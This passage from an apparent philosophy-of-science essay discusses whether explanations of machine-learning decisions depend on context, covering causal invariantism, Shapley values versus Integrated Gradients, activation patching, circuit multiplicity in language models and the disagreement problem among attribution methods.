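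### Goals and types of contrast

Wayne, like Kitcher and Salmon, reads van Fraassen as placing no limits on relevance. Wayne calls his own view constrained contextualism, and it gives a role to a discipline's goals.

One of Wayne's examples is the gravitational waves that two black holes produce as they spiral into each other. The older method applies separate approximations of Einstein's equations near the black holes and far from them, then matches the results at the boundary. A newer method borrows techniques from quantum physics and uses models that are physically impossible according to Einstein's theory. Within months, it reproduced results that had taken years to derive with the older method. Wayne used to argue that only the older method explains the waves. He now thinks the newer one can explain them too, because it helps physicists understand very different systems in the same way,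 and understanding is one of their goals.

Wayne sets three limits on the influence of goals:

- The goals must be established epistemic aims of science, such as prediction, intervention or understanding. Obtaining funding and gaining public support don't count.
- The explanation must be consistent with the mathematics and empirical content of the relevant theory.
- The content of the explanation must actually serve the goal, so a community can't simply declare that it does.

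The second limit raises a problem for his own example, since a physically impossible model isn't strictly consistent with Einstein's theory. Presumably only the model's predictions have to be consistent with it.

An invariantist could reply that the physicists are asking two questions, one about how the waves follow from Einstein's equations and one about what the waves have in common with other systems. Woodward makes a similar point about causal judgements. He accepts that they reflect people's interests, but thinks that once someone specifies a goal or a causal question, whether an answer is correct is often an objective matter.

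This disagreement makes little difference to how a ranked list should be presented. Suppose an auditor uses one list to find out what would happen if the lender deleted an income column, and an analyst uses another to predict the lender's decisions from incomplete records. Wayne could say that both lists correctly explain the same refusal, while Woodward could say that they correctly answer two different questions. Either way, each list needs a stated purpose, and neither view justifies the lender choosing a list because it will attract fewer complaints.

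*Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation* allows many kinds of explanatory relevance, but limits the role of context by treating every explanation as explaining some type of contrast. One could apply this to the two income columns. A contrast between two inputs the model might receive seems different in type from a contrast between what someone knows before and after learning a feature's value. The first would require interventional scores and the second conditional ones, so the two sets of scores would not conflict.

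Räz (2024) doubts that all explanations are contrastive in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. If a model is a simple formula with a few variables, one can explain a decision by giving the person the formula. This is a fair counterexample, but the formula doesn't rank the features, so it doesn't show that they can be ranked without a contrast. Räz also warns that a contrast can exclude what most needs explaining. An applicant who asks which small changes would have led to acceptance takes the model for granted, when they might do better to ask why the lender uses it.

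### Is every factor that makes a difference a cause?

Invariantists also have to explain why everyday causal claims seem to change with context. They usually reply that every factor that makes a difference to an outcome is equally a cause of it, and context determines only which causes are worth mentioning. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call this an egalitarian concept of causation. It implies that if lightning starts a forest fire, oxygen is just as much a cause of the fire, even though rangers have no reason to mention the oxygen.

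For a model, an egalitarian list of causes would not depend on context, but it would have no order and could be hard to compile. If we remove any one feature from the image of a husky with all three features, the animal classifier still labels it "husky", so testing the features one at a time finds no causes of the label. We find all three only when we look for the smallest sets of features whose removal would change the label. For an image network, the list would instead include nearly every pixel, because almost all of them affect the logit slightly.

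Schaffer argues that the egalitarian reply can't explain how people talk. The reply normally relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which tell speakers to be truthful, informative, clear and relevant. A ranger who says that oxygen caused the fire seems to break only the rule about relevance. Schaffer gives three reasons to think that something else is wrong with the claim:

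1. Irrelevant truths don't sound false. Kierkegaard described a madman who keeps repeating "Bang! The earth is round!" His listeners find this irrelevant, but they don't start to doubt that the earth is round. In contrast, the claim that McEnroe's tension caused him to serve does sound false.
2. People assert the opposite. The rangers will say that oxygen did *not* cause the fire. On the egalitarian view, this is just as irrelevant and also false, so the rule about relevance can't explain why they say it.
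3. Speakers can't cancel the problem. Someone who praises a job candidate's handwriting can add that they don't mean to imply that the candidate is a poor philosopher. But it doesn't help to say that oxygen caused the fire and then add that the lightning also played a role.

Schaffer admits that these arguments aren't decisive, and that invariantists might find a better explanation of the same facts.

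In *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, Montminy and Russo (2015) propose that c is a cause of e if both occurred and some relevant change to c would have led to something significantly different from e. The word "significantly" excludes trivial influences, such as the gravity of a distant planet on a rock that breaks a bottle. The relevant changes include removing c altogether and changing the situation to conform to some norm. So a gardener's failure to water the flowers caused them to wilt, but the Queen's failure to water them did not, because watering them was the gardener's job. These norms reflect human interests, but Montminy and Russo argue that they don't vary from one conversation to another.

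They think the rangers' denial is less puzzling than it looks. Rangers looking for *the* cause of the fire will not accept oxygen as the answer, but they would very likely agree that it was *a* cause, even if they saw no point in saying so.

Montminy and Russo accept that irrelevance isn't enough for other denials. They point out that speakers often mean more than their words literally express. If Roger has scraped his knee and someone says he isn't going to die, they mean he won't die from the scrape. Similarly, someone who denies that drinking hemlock *at noon* killed Socrates means that the time made no difference.

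They treat McEnroe's tension as a borderline cause of his serve, because without it he would still have served, only less awkwardly. Saying that the tension caused the serve also sounds wrong because it suggests that being tense affected whether he served. They compare this to saying that a loud noise killed someone when the noise was a gunshot, which is true but wrongly suggests that a silencer would have saved the victim.

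Montminy and Russo then argue that contextualism would let people truthfully deny some obviously true claims. An assassin considers putting 10 milligrams of poison in a victim's coffee but uses 5, and either dose would have been fatal. If the only alternative anyone has in mind is the larger dose, Schaffer's view implies that people could truthfully say the 5 milligrams did not cause the death, but nobody would say that. Likewise, the visitors from Venus may take the lightning for granted, but they would hardly deny that it was a cause of the fire.

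The poison example is a serious problem for Schaffer, and it is more persuasive than Montminy and Russo's guess about what the rangers would say. But both sides agree about explicit contrasts, such as that using 5 milligrams rather than 10 did not cause the victim to die rather than survive. They can also agree that the muzzle scores 0 for "husky rather than shih-tzu". They disagree about sentences that leave out the contrast, such as "the muzzle contributed to the label", but a tool that states its foil doesn't need to use those sentences.

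Montminy and Russo's account also doesn't rank causes. A change is relevant if any norm supports it, so we could compare the refused applicant with the average applicant, a barely approved one or both. Income, debt and credit history would then all be causes of the low score. To say which mattered most, we would still have to choose a comparison.

### Selection as a separate kind of judgement

Bebb and Beebee explain why most experiments can't show whether people really regard background conditions as causes. Participants usually have to choose one factor or rate a single factor in isolation, so someone who thinks two factors are both causes may just pick the more noteworthy one.

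Studies that avoid this problem have produced mixed results. In one by Wesley Buckwalter, a computer deleted emails because two people had logged on, one of them against the rules. When participants could answer that it happened because *both* had logged on, more than 90% did. This supports the egalitarian view. But when participants in another study rated whether each driver in a car crash was "one of the causes", breaking a rule still influenced their ratings. Only 38% agreed even slightly that the driver who had broken no rule was a cause. Reminding participants beforehand that the crash had many causes made no difference.

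Learning how people select causes might not settle the question either. Some philosophers think people select abnormal causes because normal alternatives come to mind more easily. Bebb and Beebee point out that Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe regard this as a competent use of the concept of causation, while Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer regard it as a bias. The two sides agree about the psychology but disagree about whether the resulting judgements are correct.

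Woodward avoids this choice by holding that causal judgements come in several kinds, which answer different questions, and that there is no single concept of causation to get right. Selection, which follows regular patterns and has practical uses, is only one of these kinds.

Other causal judgements don't depend on what is normal. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first, her throw broke the bottle, however often either of them throws rocks. Similarly, whether a poison killed someone doesn't depend on how often other people take it. Woodward concludes that the influence of norms on which causes people select doesn't threaten the objectivity of causal claims in general.

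This helps explain why two attributions of the same decision can both be useful. When SHAP compares a person with a pool of real applicants, it behaves somewhat like causal selection, because common characteristics tend to get less credit, as being male did in the removal company example. But an auditor checking for discrimination needs a score that doesn't depend on how many women applied.

### Pluralism about explaining machine learning

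Räz accepts that explanations of machine learning depend on context, because people may want to explain different parts of a system, have different contrasts in mind, or have different levels of expertise. But he rejects the more radical idea that the person who asks a question can decide what counts as an adequate answer. If someone asks which small changes to their application would reverse a decision, the answer has to be based on facts about the model's boundary between acceptance and refusal, even if "small" isn't precisely defined.

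Specifying the question more fully doesn't settle which explanation to give, because an expert and a layperson can ask exactly the same question and need different explanations. Räz thinks an explanation has to be both based on facts and possible to grasp, and these requirements often conflict. A complete account of a decision would include the training data and the whole training process, which is more than anyone could take in. A developer may want scores for 50 features, and a customer for only three. The shorter list is easier to grasp but could mislead the customer if it doesn't show how much it leaves out.

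Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation by what they help people to change:

| Type | What it does |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Exposes the model's inner mechanisms |
| Explication | Makes an output understandable |
| Expectation | Gives stable generalisations about the model's behaviour |
| Role | Justifies using the model in its social setting |

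Each type has its own standard of success, and none replaces the others. A list of the features behind one refusal can therefore be a good explication without justifying the lender's use of the model. This pluralism is compatible with invariantism, because each type of question could still have only one correct answer. To challenge invariantism, we need a case in which the same question has more than one correct answer.

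### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose a forestry model estimates the amount of timber in a tree as

f = x₁ · x₂²

where x₁ is the tree's height and x₂ is its diameter. We choose units in which both equal 1 for the actual tree, so its output is also 1. The reference is no tree at all, with a height and diameter of 0. The output, the reference and the features are now fixed, and there is a total of 1 to divide between height and diameter.

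The Shapley value averages each feature's credit over the two possible orders of adding the features. If we add height first, the output stays at 0 until we add diameter, so diameter gets all the credit. In the other order, height gets all the credit. Each feature therefore scores 1/2.

Integrated Gradients increases both features together. When both equal α, the output's sensitivity to height is x₂² = α², and its sensitivity to diameter is 2x₁x₂ = 2α². The scores are the averages of these as α goes from 0 to 1:

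- height: ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3
- diameter: ∫₀¹ 2α² dα = 2/3

The Shapley value gives the two features equal scores, while Integrated Gradients gives diameter twice the score of height. The Shapley value uses only the outputs with neither feature, one of them or both, so its scores would be the same if the model raised the diameter to the hundredth power instead of squaring it. Integrated Gradients also uses how the output changes in between. For a tree of any size, making it 1% wider adds about 2% to the timber, while making it 1% taller adds 1%.

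An invariantist can say that the methods answer different questions, since one concerns the average over possible orders and the other concerns features that grow in proportion. For a real tree, this is a good reply. The tree did grow from nothing, and at each moment we can divide the new timber between growth in height and growth in diameter. The totals depend on how it grew:

| How the tree grew | Height | Diameter |
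|---|---|---|
| To its full diameter before gaining any height | 1 | 0 |
| Diameter ahead of height (x₂ = √x₁) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| In proportion (x₂ = x₁) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Height ahead of diameter (x₂ = x₁²) | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| To its full height before gaining any diameter | 0 | 1 |

No real tree could grow in the order shown in the first or last row, but those are the two orders that the Shapley value averages. Yearly measurements of the tree could show which division was closest to the truth. The question "How much of the timber came from growth in height?" therefore has one correct answer, which depends on the tree's history.

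In most attributions, the input never actually changed from the reference to its current value. For example, a photograph of a husky didn't start as a black image, and a refused applicant didn't start as the average applicant. The path between the reference and the actual input exists only in the calculation, so we can't determine which path is correct from facts about the model and the two inputs.

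People can usually say which foil or reference they have in mind without knowing anything about attribution methods. A refused applicant knows whether they want a comparison with their neighbour or with the average customer. But most applicants would have no preference between dividing a joint effect by averaging over orders and dividing it by following a straight line, because they never had either rule in mind. It is therefore hard to treat the rule for dividing the credit as an unstated part of their question. Including the rule does guarantee a single answer, but only because the question becomes what score a particular method, such as Integrated Gradients, gives.

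The purpose of a question can sometimes determine which attribution is correct. For example, someone who plans to grow slightly larger trees of the same shape has a good reason to care that diameter matters twice as much as height. But if someone asks only how much each feature contributed, and the features acted jointly, the question has no single correct answer, so claim (c) is right in such cases.

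Neither rule is simply better, because both depend on how we describe the features. If the model used the trunk's cross-sectional area instead of its diameter, the formula would become height times area, and Integrated Gradients would give each feature 1/2. Area and diameter contain the same information about a round trunk, and the model's estimate for every tree would stay the same. The Shapley value avoids this problem, but its scores can change when we group features, as they did with the match and the dry leaves.

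This indeterminacy has limits, because it affects only the joint part of the output. Suppose again that the animal classifier's husky logit includes the extra term 4MB. Compared with the blank image, the muzzle, blue eyes and pointed ears still add 3, 2 and 2 on their own, and the extra 4 belongs to the muzzle and eyes together. As long as neither gets a negative share of it, the possible scores are

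- muzzle: between 3 and 7
- blue eyes: between 2 and 6
- pointed ears: exactly 2

Blue eyes outrank the muzzle only if they get more than 2.5 of the 4 points. Pointed ears can't outrank either of the other features, however we divide the joint effect. Räz hopes that each reasonable request for an explanation will have a limited set of acceptable answers, and these ranges are one such set.

We can also leave the 4 points undivided and list them as the joint contribution of the muzzle and eyes. This comparison has only one correct list, but the list doesn't show whether the muzzle or the eyes mattered more. It also becomes impractically long for models with many features, since 20 features can have more than a million joint effects.

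## Explanations in terms of a model's internal components

The scores for the muzzle and blue eyes describe how the output depends on the input, but not how the network computes the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain that computation in terms of the network's internal parts. Those parts exist regardless of what question we ask, so one might hope that such an explanation would need no contrast or reference input.

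Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, which processes the information at each word. GPT-2 small, a common test model, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. The circuit behind a behaviour can be a set of these components or of the connections between them. Some researchers build circuits from sparse-autoencoder features instead.

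### Swapping one activation

The standard tool for finding circuits is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that matter, a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the model on the Colosseum sentence and record the output.
2. Run it on a counterfactual input, such as "The Louvre is in", and save each component's activation.
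3. Run it on the Colosseum sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the Louvre sentence.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat this for the other components.

For the fourth step, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends measuring the change in the difference between two logits, divided by the gap in that difference between the two unpatched runs. Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 4 for the Colosseum sentence and −4 for the Louvre sentence, a gap of 8. If swapping one attention head's activation lowers the difference from 4 to 1, the head accounts for 3/8 of the gap.

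This calculation contains both of the contrasts that attributions to inputs need. "Paris" is the foil, and the Louvre sentence is the reference input.

The result also depends on the direction of the swap. A researcher can put Louvre activations into the Colosseum run and see what breaks the answer "Rome", or put Colosseum activations into the Louvre run and see what restores it. Suppose a component passes on a signal only when two earlier components are both active. Breaking either one stops the signal, so the first method finds both. Restoring only one isn't enough, so the second method finds neither. If either component is enough by itself, the first method finds neither and the second finds both.

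### One name or the word order

The choice of counterfactual input determines what the experiment tests for. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the Louvre sentence helps find where the model handles the landmark, whereas the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" helps find where it represents the language.

Another example comes from the most studied task in this field, indirect object identification. The model is given "After Nick and John …, Nick offered a nail to", where the missing words describe a visit to a car dealership, and should continue with "John". Suppose it does this with three components. The first detects whether the third name repeats an earlier one. The second uses this to record whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. The third signals that the next word should be a name. The table shows which activations would change in two counterfactual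 sentences.

| Counterfactual sentence | Repetition | Position | Name next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name differs: "After Nick and John …, Bob offered a nail to" | Changes | Changes | Same |
| Word order differs: "After John and Nick …, Nick offered a nail to" | Same | Changes | Same |

A swap can affect the output only if the two activations differ. Swapping in activations from the sentence with Bob therefore identifies the repetition and position components, while swapping in activations from the sentence with the new word order identifies only the position component. After the second swap, the position component would point to the first name, and the model would answer "Nick", even though "John" is the right answer to both sentences.

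Neither sentence picks out the third component, although the model might not produce a name at all without it. A black pixel scores zero against a black image for the same reason, and the rangers leave out the oxygen for a similar one.

Setting the third component's activation to zero would show its importance. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend this for anyone who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name. They argue that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit, because the method of disabling components is part of the task.

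Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny transformer that computes, at each point in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are x's. Researchers compiled it from a known program instead of training it, so they knew exactly how it worked. One connection carries information that the model uses only to tell where each character is. Swapping in an activation from another text leaves the positions unchanged, so under that test the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit, but it does count when the activation is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the position information.

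In an earlier test, the three search algorithms seemed to fail because they used swaps but were judged against the circuit for zeros. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit for swaps, all three recovered it perfectly. This is good evidence for claim (b), at least in a model this small, because once the question was complete, it had one answer, which the algorithms found.

In trained models, the choice of testing method can change how good a circuit looks. The first paper to describe the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods, some of which gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

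Zhang and Nanda found that the way an input is corrupted can also change which layers seem important. When they added random noise to the name of a landmark, patching in GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak at MLP blocks around layer 16. When they replaced the name with that of another landmark, the peak was much weaker. They prefer replacement because they suspect that noise puts the model into states it would never normally reach. Critics of interventional Shapley values similarly object to implausible inputs.

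### A benchmark with fixed counterfactuals

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate behaviour inside language models. They write that the counterfactual input "defines the task to a large extent", so they supply fixed counterfactuals for every example. Their tasks are name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

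Both sentences in the table come from this benchmark. It uses the sentence with Bob to test circuits, and the one with the new word order, among others, to test whether a method can find where a model stores a given piece of information. Mueller and colleagues note that if the counterfactual contains a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which is different from producing the right name.

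They also say that the metric helps define the task. Some researchers want the components that help a model answer correctly, and others want every component with a strong effect, including those that make the answer worse. The benchmark has a separate score for each aim.

Fixing the question makes the comparison fair, but it also favours methods designed for that question. One fast approximation to patching had an error of 0.03 on name completion in GPT-2 small when it used the benchmark's counterfactuals, and 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues expected this result, because the test used the same counterfactuals. On a model with a known circuit, the version using average activations did slightly better, scoring 0.78 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

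*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition that kept the fixed pairs, so entrants could compare their results. But a team that used other sentences could find a different circuit, and both circuits could be correct.

### 45,543 readings of one network

Fixing the question may not be enough to single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) fixed both the behaviour to explain and the criteria for a valid explanation, then counted the explanations that met those criteria. Their networks were small enough to search exhaustively.

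The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a small network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

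For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. We can use either description as long as it is consistent with how the next neurons use the activation.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two possible algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

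As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

The 85 circuits need not conflict, because two parts of a network can each produce the right answers alone, just as blue eyes alone and a muzzle with pointed ears are each sufficient reasons for "husky". They conflict only if someone presents each as *the* mechanism. The logic-gate readings conflict more directly, because they assign different algorithms to the same neurons.

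These readings support claim (c), but only for the criteria that Méloux and colleagues tested. A stricter criterion might rule out most of the readings. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit wasn't enough in their experiments. They also consider whether uniqueness matters, since someone who only wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that makes this possible.

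### Different circuits, same computation

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason to worry less about differences between circuits. They studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy a word from earlier in a sequence of random words. They varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits.

Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but the connections found only for one group of words also helped with the others, so the difference did not show that the models used different mechanisms. In every model except the smallest, a core that most of the word groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests did detect real differences in small transformers that had learned two separate rules.

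On this evidence, "Which connections does the model use to copy words?" has many answers, while "Does it copy rare words differently from common ones?" has one, which is no. The second question is coarser because it groups all the circuits that do the same thing. Makou and colleagues didn't test for differences at particular word positions or within components, so a finer question might have a different answer.

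Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Position* that researchers state such groupings, the quantity they want to measure and the interventions they allow. They say that if disabling a circuit changes a model's behaviour, this shows the effect of disabling it in that way, but "not yet a unique localisation".

### Sampling error and changed questions

A circuit can also vary because the researcher used too few examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, separate this from the effect of the counterfactual. They define the importance of component e as

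S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

where Y is the measured output, x is the actual input, x′ is the counterfactual one, and Mₑ(x′) is the component's activation when the model reads x′. The score belongs to a component and a pair of inputs, so a component has no importance of its own until someone supplies the pair.

Even when they calculated the scores exactly, the scores varied a lot between pairs. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean. To see how this affected circuits, they resampled the examples 100 times and repeated the search each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56.

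Méloux and colleagues also created counterfactuals by adding different amounts of noise to the input. The circuits changed again, and their overlap varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. They treat changing the amount of noise as changing the question, because different components may respond to small and large disturbances.

More data should reduce the first kind of variation, since all the samples estimate the same average, but it won't make the circuits for weak and strong noise agree if the model really responds to them differently.

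### One behaviour, 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured the combined effect of such choices. The motive was legal, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be poor evidence of this if a second competent analyst would have reported a different one.

Mahale studied name completion in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, taking every option from published software. The design, fixed in advance, had 18,480 combinations. One of the search objectives crashed, which left 15,840. No circuit met the required standard in 52.3% of these, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

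A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers it mainly used and how large it was. If we pick two of the 7,561 analyses at random, there is a 73.2% chance that their claims differ. The most common claim, from 41.1% of analyses, was that the behaviour depended on a widely distributed circuit in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, was that it depended on a sparse circuit in the late layers.

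Mahale says that these two claims contradict each other, but both may be true because they describe circuits of different sizes. A model's few strongest connections could be in its late layers while most of the connections with any effect are in its early ones. Some of the other conflicts are only about size. When the claims mention only the layers, 57.3% of pairs conflict, and this falls to 27.1% when we also compare only circuits of the same size. The remaining conflicts are harder to explain away because they are about where circuits of equal size are located.

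Mahale also calculated how much conflict would remain if all analysts agreed on one of the seven choices. The last column of the table shows whether each choice changes the question.

| Choice that analysts agree on | Conflict left | Does it change the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | Yes: what counts as an effect |
| How to disable components | 70.1% | Yes: what the model is compared with |
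| Search objective | 70.2% | Partly: it guides the search, but also says which output to track |
| Size threshold | 70.7% | Partly: how much of the circuit to report |
| Corruption distribution | 70.9% | Yes: which counterfactual sentences to use |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% | Slightly: which sentences to explain |
| Random seed | 73.1% | No: which prompts the sample happens to include |

The corruption distribution is the closest thing here to a reference input. If analysts disagreed mainly because they used different counterfactual sentences for comparison, agreeing on those sentences should have removed most of the conflict, but it removed only 2.2 percentage points. Two of the seven ways of disabling components don't use counterfactual sentences, which limits how much this agreement could achieve. The result is still evidence against the choice of counterfactual sentences causing most of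 the disagreement.

Agreeing on the metric helped most, and the four metrics do measure different things. The first measures how much worse the model gets without the circuit, and the second measures how well the circuit works alone. The third compares the probabilities of all possible next words, and the fourth only those of the two names. However, the metric also affected which circuits were left to compare. Almost every analysis that used the first metric produced a claim, compared with 22% of those that used the second. Some of the 13.8-point reduction may therefore come from comparing circuits of more similar sizes.

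The table changes one choice at a time, and it shows that no single choice fixes the problem. Agreeing on the metric, the counterfactual sentences, the prompts and the way of disabling components all at once might remove much more of the conflict than agreeing on any one of them. Until someone reports how much conflict would remain, we won't know whether a question that specified all of them would still have several answers.

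Mahale considered whether the circuits might be interchangeable despite their differences, like those of Makou and colleagues. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on a given example 60% of the time, hardly more than chance would produce given their accuracy. Mahale concluded that they weren't interchangeable. But the smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, so many of them barely performed the task. Agreement reached 92% among the most accurate circuits, although they still made their few mistakes on different examples. Makou and colleagues compared circuits that mostly worked, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

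The circuits do carry some information. Random circuits of the same size led to conflicting claims 42.3% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the circuits the search found.

All of these figures come from one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared. Larger models have more layers and components about which explanations can disagree, and Mahale doesn't predict whether this would raise or lower the amount of conflict.

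## Comparing and evaluating attribution methods

Two attribution methods may rank the reasons for a refused loan differently because they answer different questions, because they use different rules to divide a joint effect among features, or because at least one of them estimates its scores inaccurately. Of these causes, only inaccurate estimation is necessarily a mistake.

Exact methods can disagree, as they do on the lender's formula, 10 × income − debt + 4 × credit history. The gradient, which is the effect of one more unit of each feature, is (10, −1, 4), so debt ranks last. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's actual value, which for this formula gives the effect of raising the feature from zero to that value. For the refused applicant, the result is (40, −30, 20), so debt ranks above credit history.

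In the timber model, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients divided the same total differently between height and diameter because they use different allocation rules. More computation should bring a noisy estimate closer to its target, but it would not reduce this difference.

Sarpong and Commey propose sorting disagreements by first checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing their references and value functions, and then measuring each method's numerical error. If all of these match, the disagreement is substantive. The remaining difference is mainly the allocation rule, and a question about a joint effect may have no single correct answer.

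They also say that when methods make different choices, their disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model", which goes too far. If the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients disagree when computed exactly from the same reference, the model must contain a joint effect, because the two methods agree on every model that is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Similarly, if exact interventional and conditional scores disagree, the features must be statistically dependent.

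### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought scores from different methods were not directly comparable, but most still expected the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs. One interviewee had seen two explanations of a refused loan in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

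Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants, and on news articles and photographs. Two were KernelSHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input). The other four were the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

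For the defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We should expect this if the methods measure different things. The first pair measures sensitivity to small changes, and the second measures contributions relative to a reference.

The amount of disagreement also varied greatly between datasets. For news articles, pairs of methods usually put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were regions of the image, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that granularity may explain the difference, but the methods also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect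 of granularity.

The methods disagreed about as much for neural networks as for simpler models, or more. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models make it harder to find "the true explanation", so methods produce "differently false explanations". It is also possible that every method is accurate but answers a different question, and that the answers are more similar when the model is simple.

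In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They often chose KernelSHAP. But in 86% of responses about how to resolve disagreements, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Later work has separated some of the causes of disagreement. *GRANITE* (2026) distinguishes disagreement about how to fill in absent features from disagreement about joint effects. In its toy example, one feature adds twice its value to the output and has no joint effects. The interventional version credits the feature with only that term, but the conditional version adds another term because the feature is correlated with a second one. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, examines how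 explanations change when a single method uses different replacements for the removed parts of an image. It also warns that explanations can agree and all be wrong.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the method fixed and compares models that make the same predictions. If their explanations disagree, they can all still be correct because each explains a different model, as with the models that read different copies of an applicant's income.

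One early response was to train models on which the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives developers a way to control, during training, how much the methods disagree. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but it doesn't show which explanation of the original model was right, or whether only one was.

### Sampling noise and changed backgrounds

Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with a random sample of past applicants instead of all of them. Compared with the averages for all past applicants, debt lowers the applicant's score by 10 and credit history lowers it by 12. If the people in the sample happen to have average debts of $18,500 instead of $20,000, and average histories of 7.5 years instead of 8, debt lowers the score by 11.5 and credit history lowers it by 10, so debt becomes the main reason for the refusal.

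This is sampling noise, and a larger sample should bring the scores back towards −10 and −12. But adding more past applicants won't bring them to −2 and 0, because those scores for debt and credit history come from the comparison with a barely approved applicant, which has a different target.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* measured how much scores vary when researchers rerun SHAP on the same model and person, using a new sample of 100 background cases each time. In one example, a neural network gave a loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One run ranked the size of the loan, its duration and the applicant's existing credits highest. Another run ranked three different features highest: savings, checking account status and credit history.

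The amount of variation depended on the data. With the same type of network, the most important feature differed across five runs for 8% of the applicants in this dataset, but for 68% of the borrowers in a larger one. The scores themselves changed little by the study's measure of distance, but many features had similar scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

The larger dataset has only ten features, so SHAP could evaluate all 1,024 sets of them. Each run's scores were therefore essentially exact for a comparison with the 100 people in its sample. They were noisy only as estimates of a comparison with everyone in the training data. When the sample grew from 100 people to 1,600, the share of pairs of runs with different top-three features fell from 49% to 19%.

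Another way to reduce the variation is to use k-means clustering to replace the background data with a small set of typical cases. This made the scores much more stable, but it also changed what they measured. For a decision tree trained on the larger dataset, 89% of the k-means explanations differed in their top three features from the explanation based on all the training data, compared with only 6% of the explanations based on random samples. A developer who checked only whether reruns agreed would prefer k-means, even if they wanted to compare borrowers with the whole dataset.

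Using all the background data doesn't always remove the noise. The first dataset has 16 features and therefore 65,536 sets of features, of which SHAP evaluated at most 1,024. The top three features still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks, probably because SHAP also samples the sets of features. The study recommends running SHAP several times and reporting how the scores vary. This is a good way to measure noise, but it doesn't show whether the background was the right choice.

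### Deletion and insertion tests

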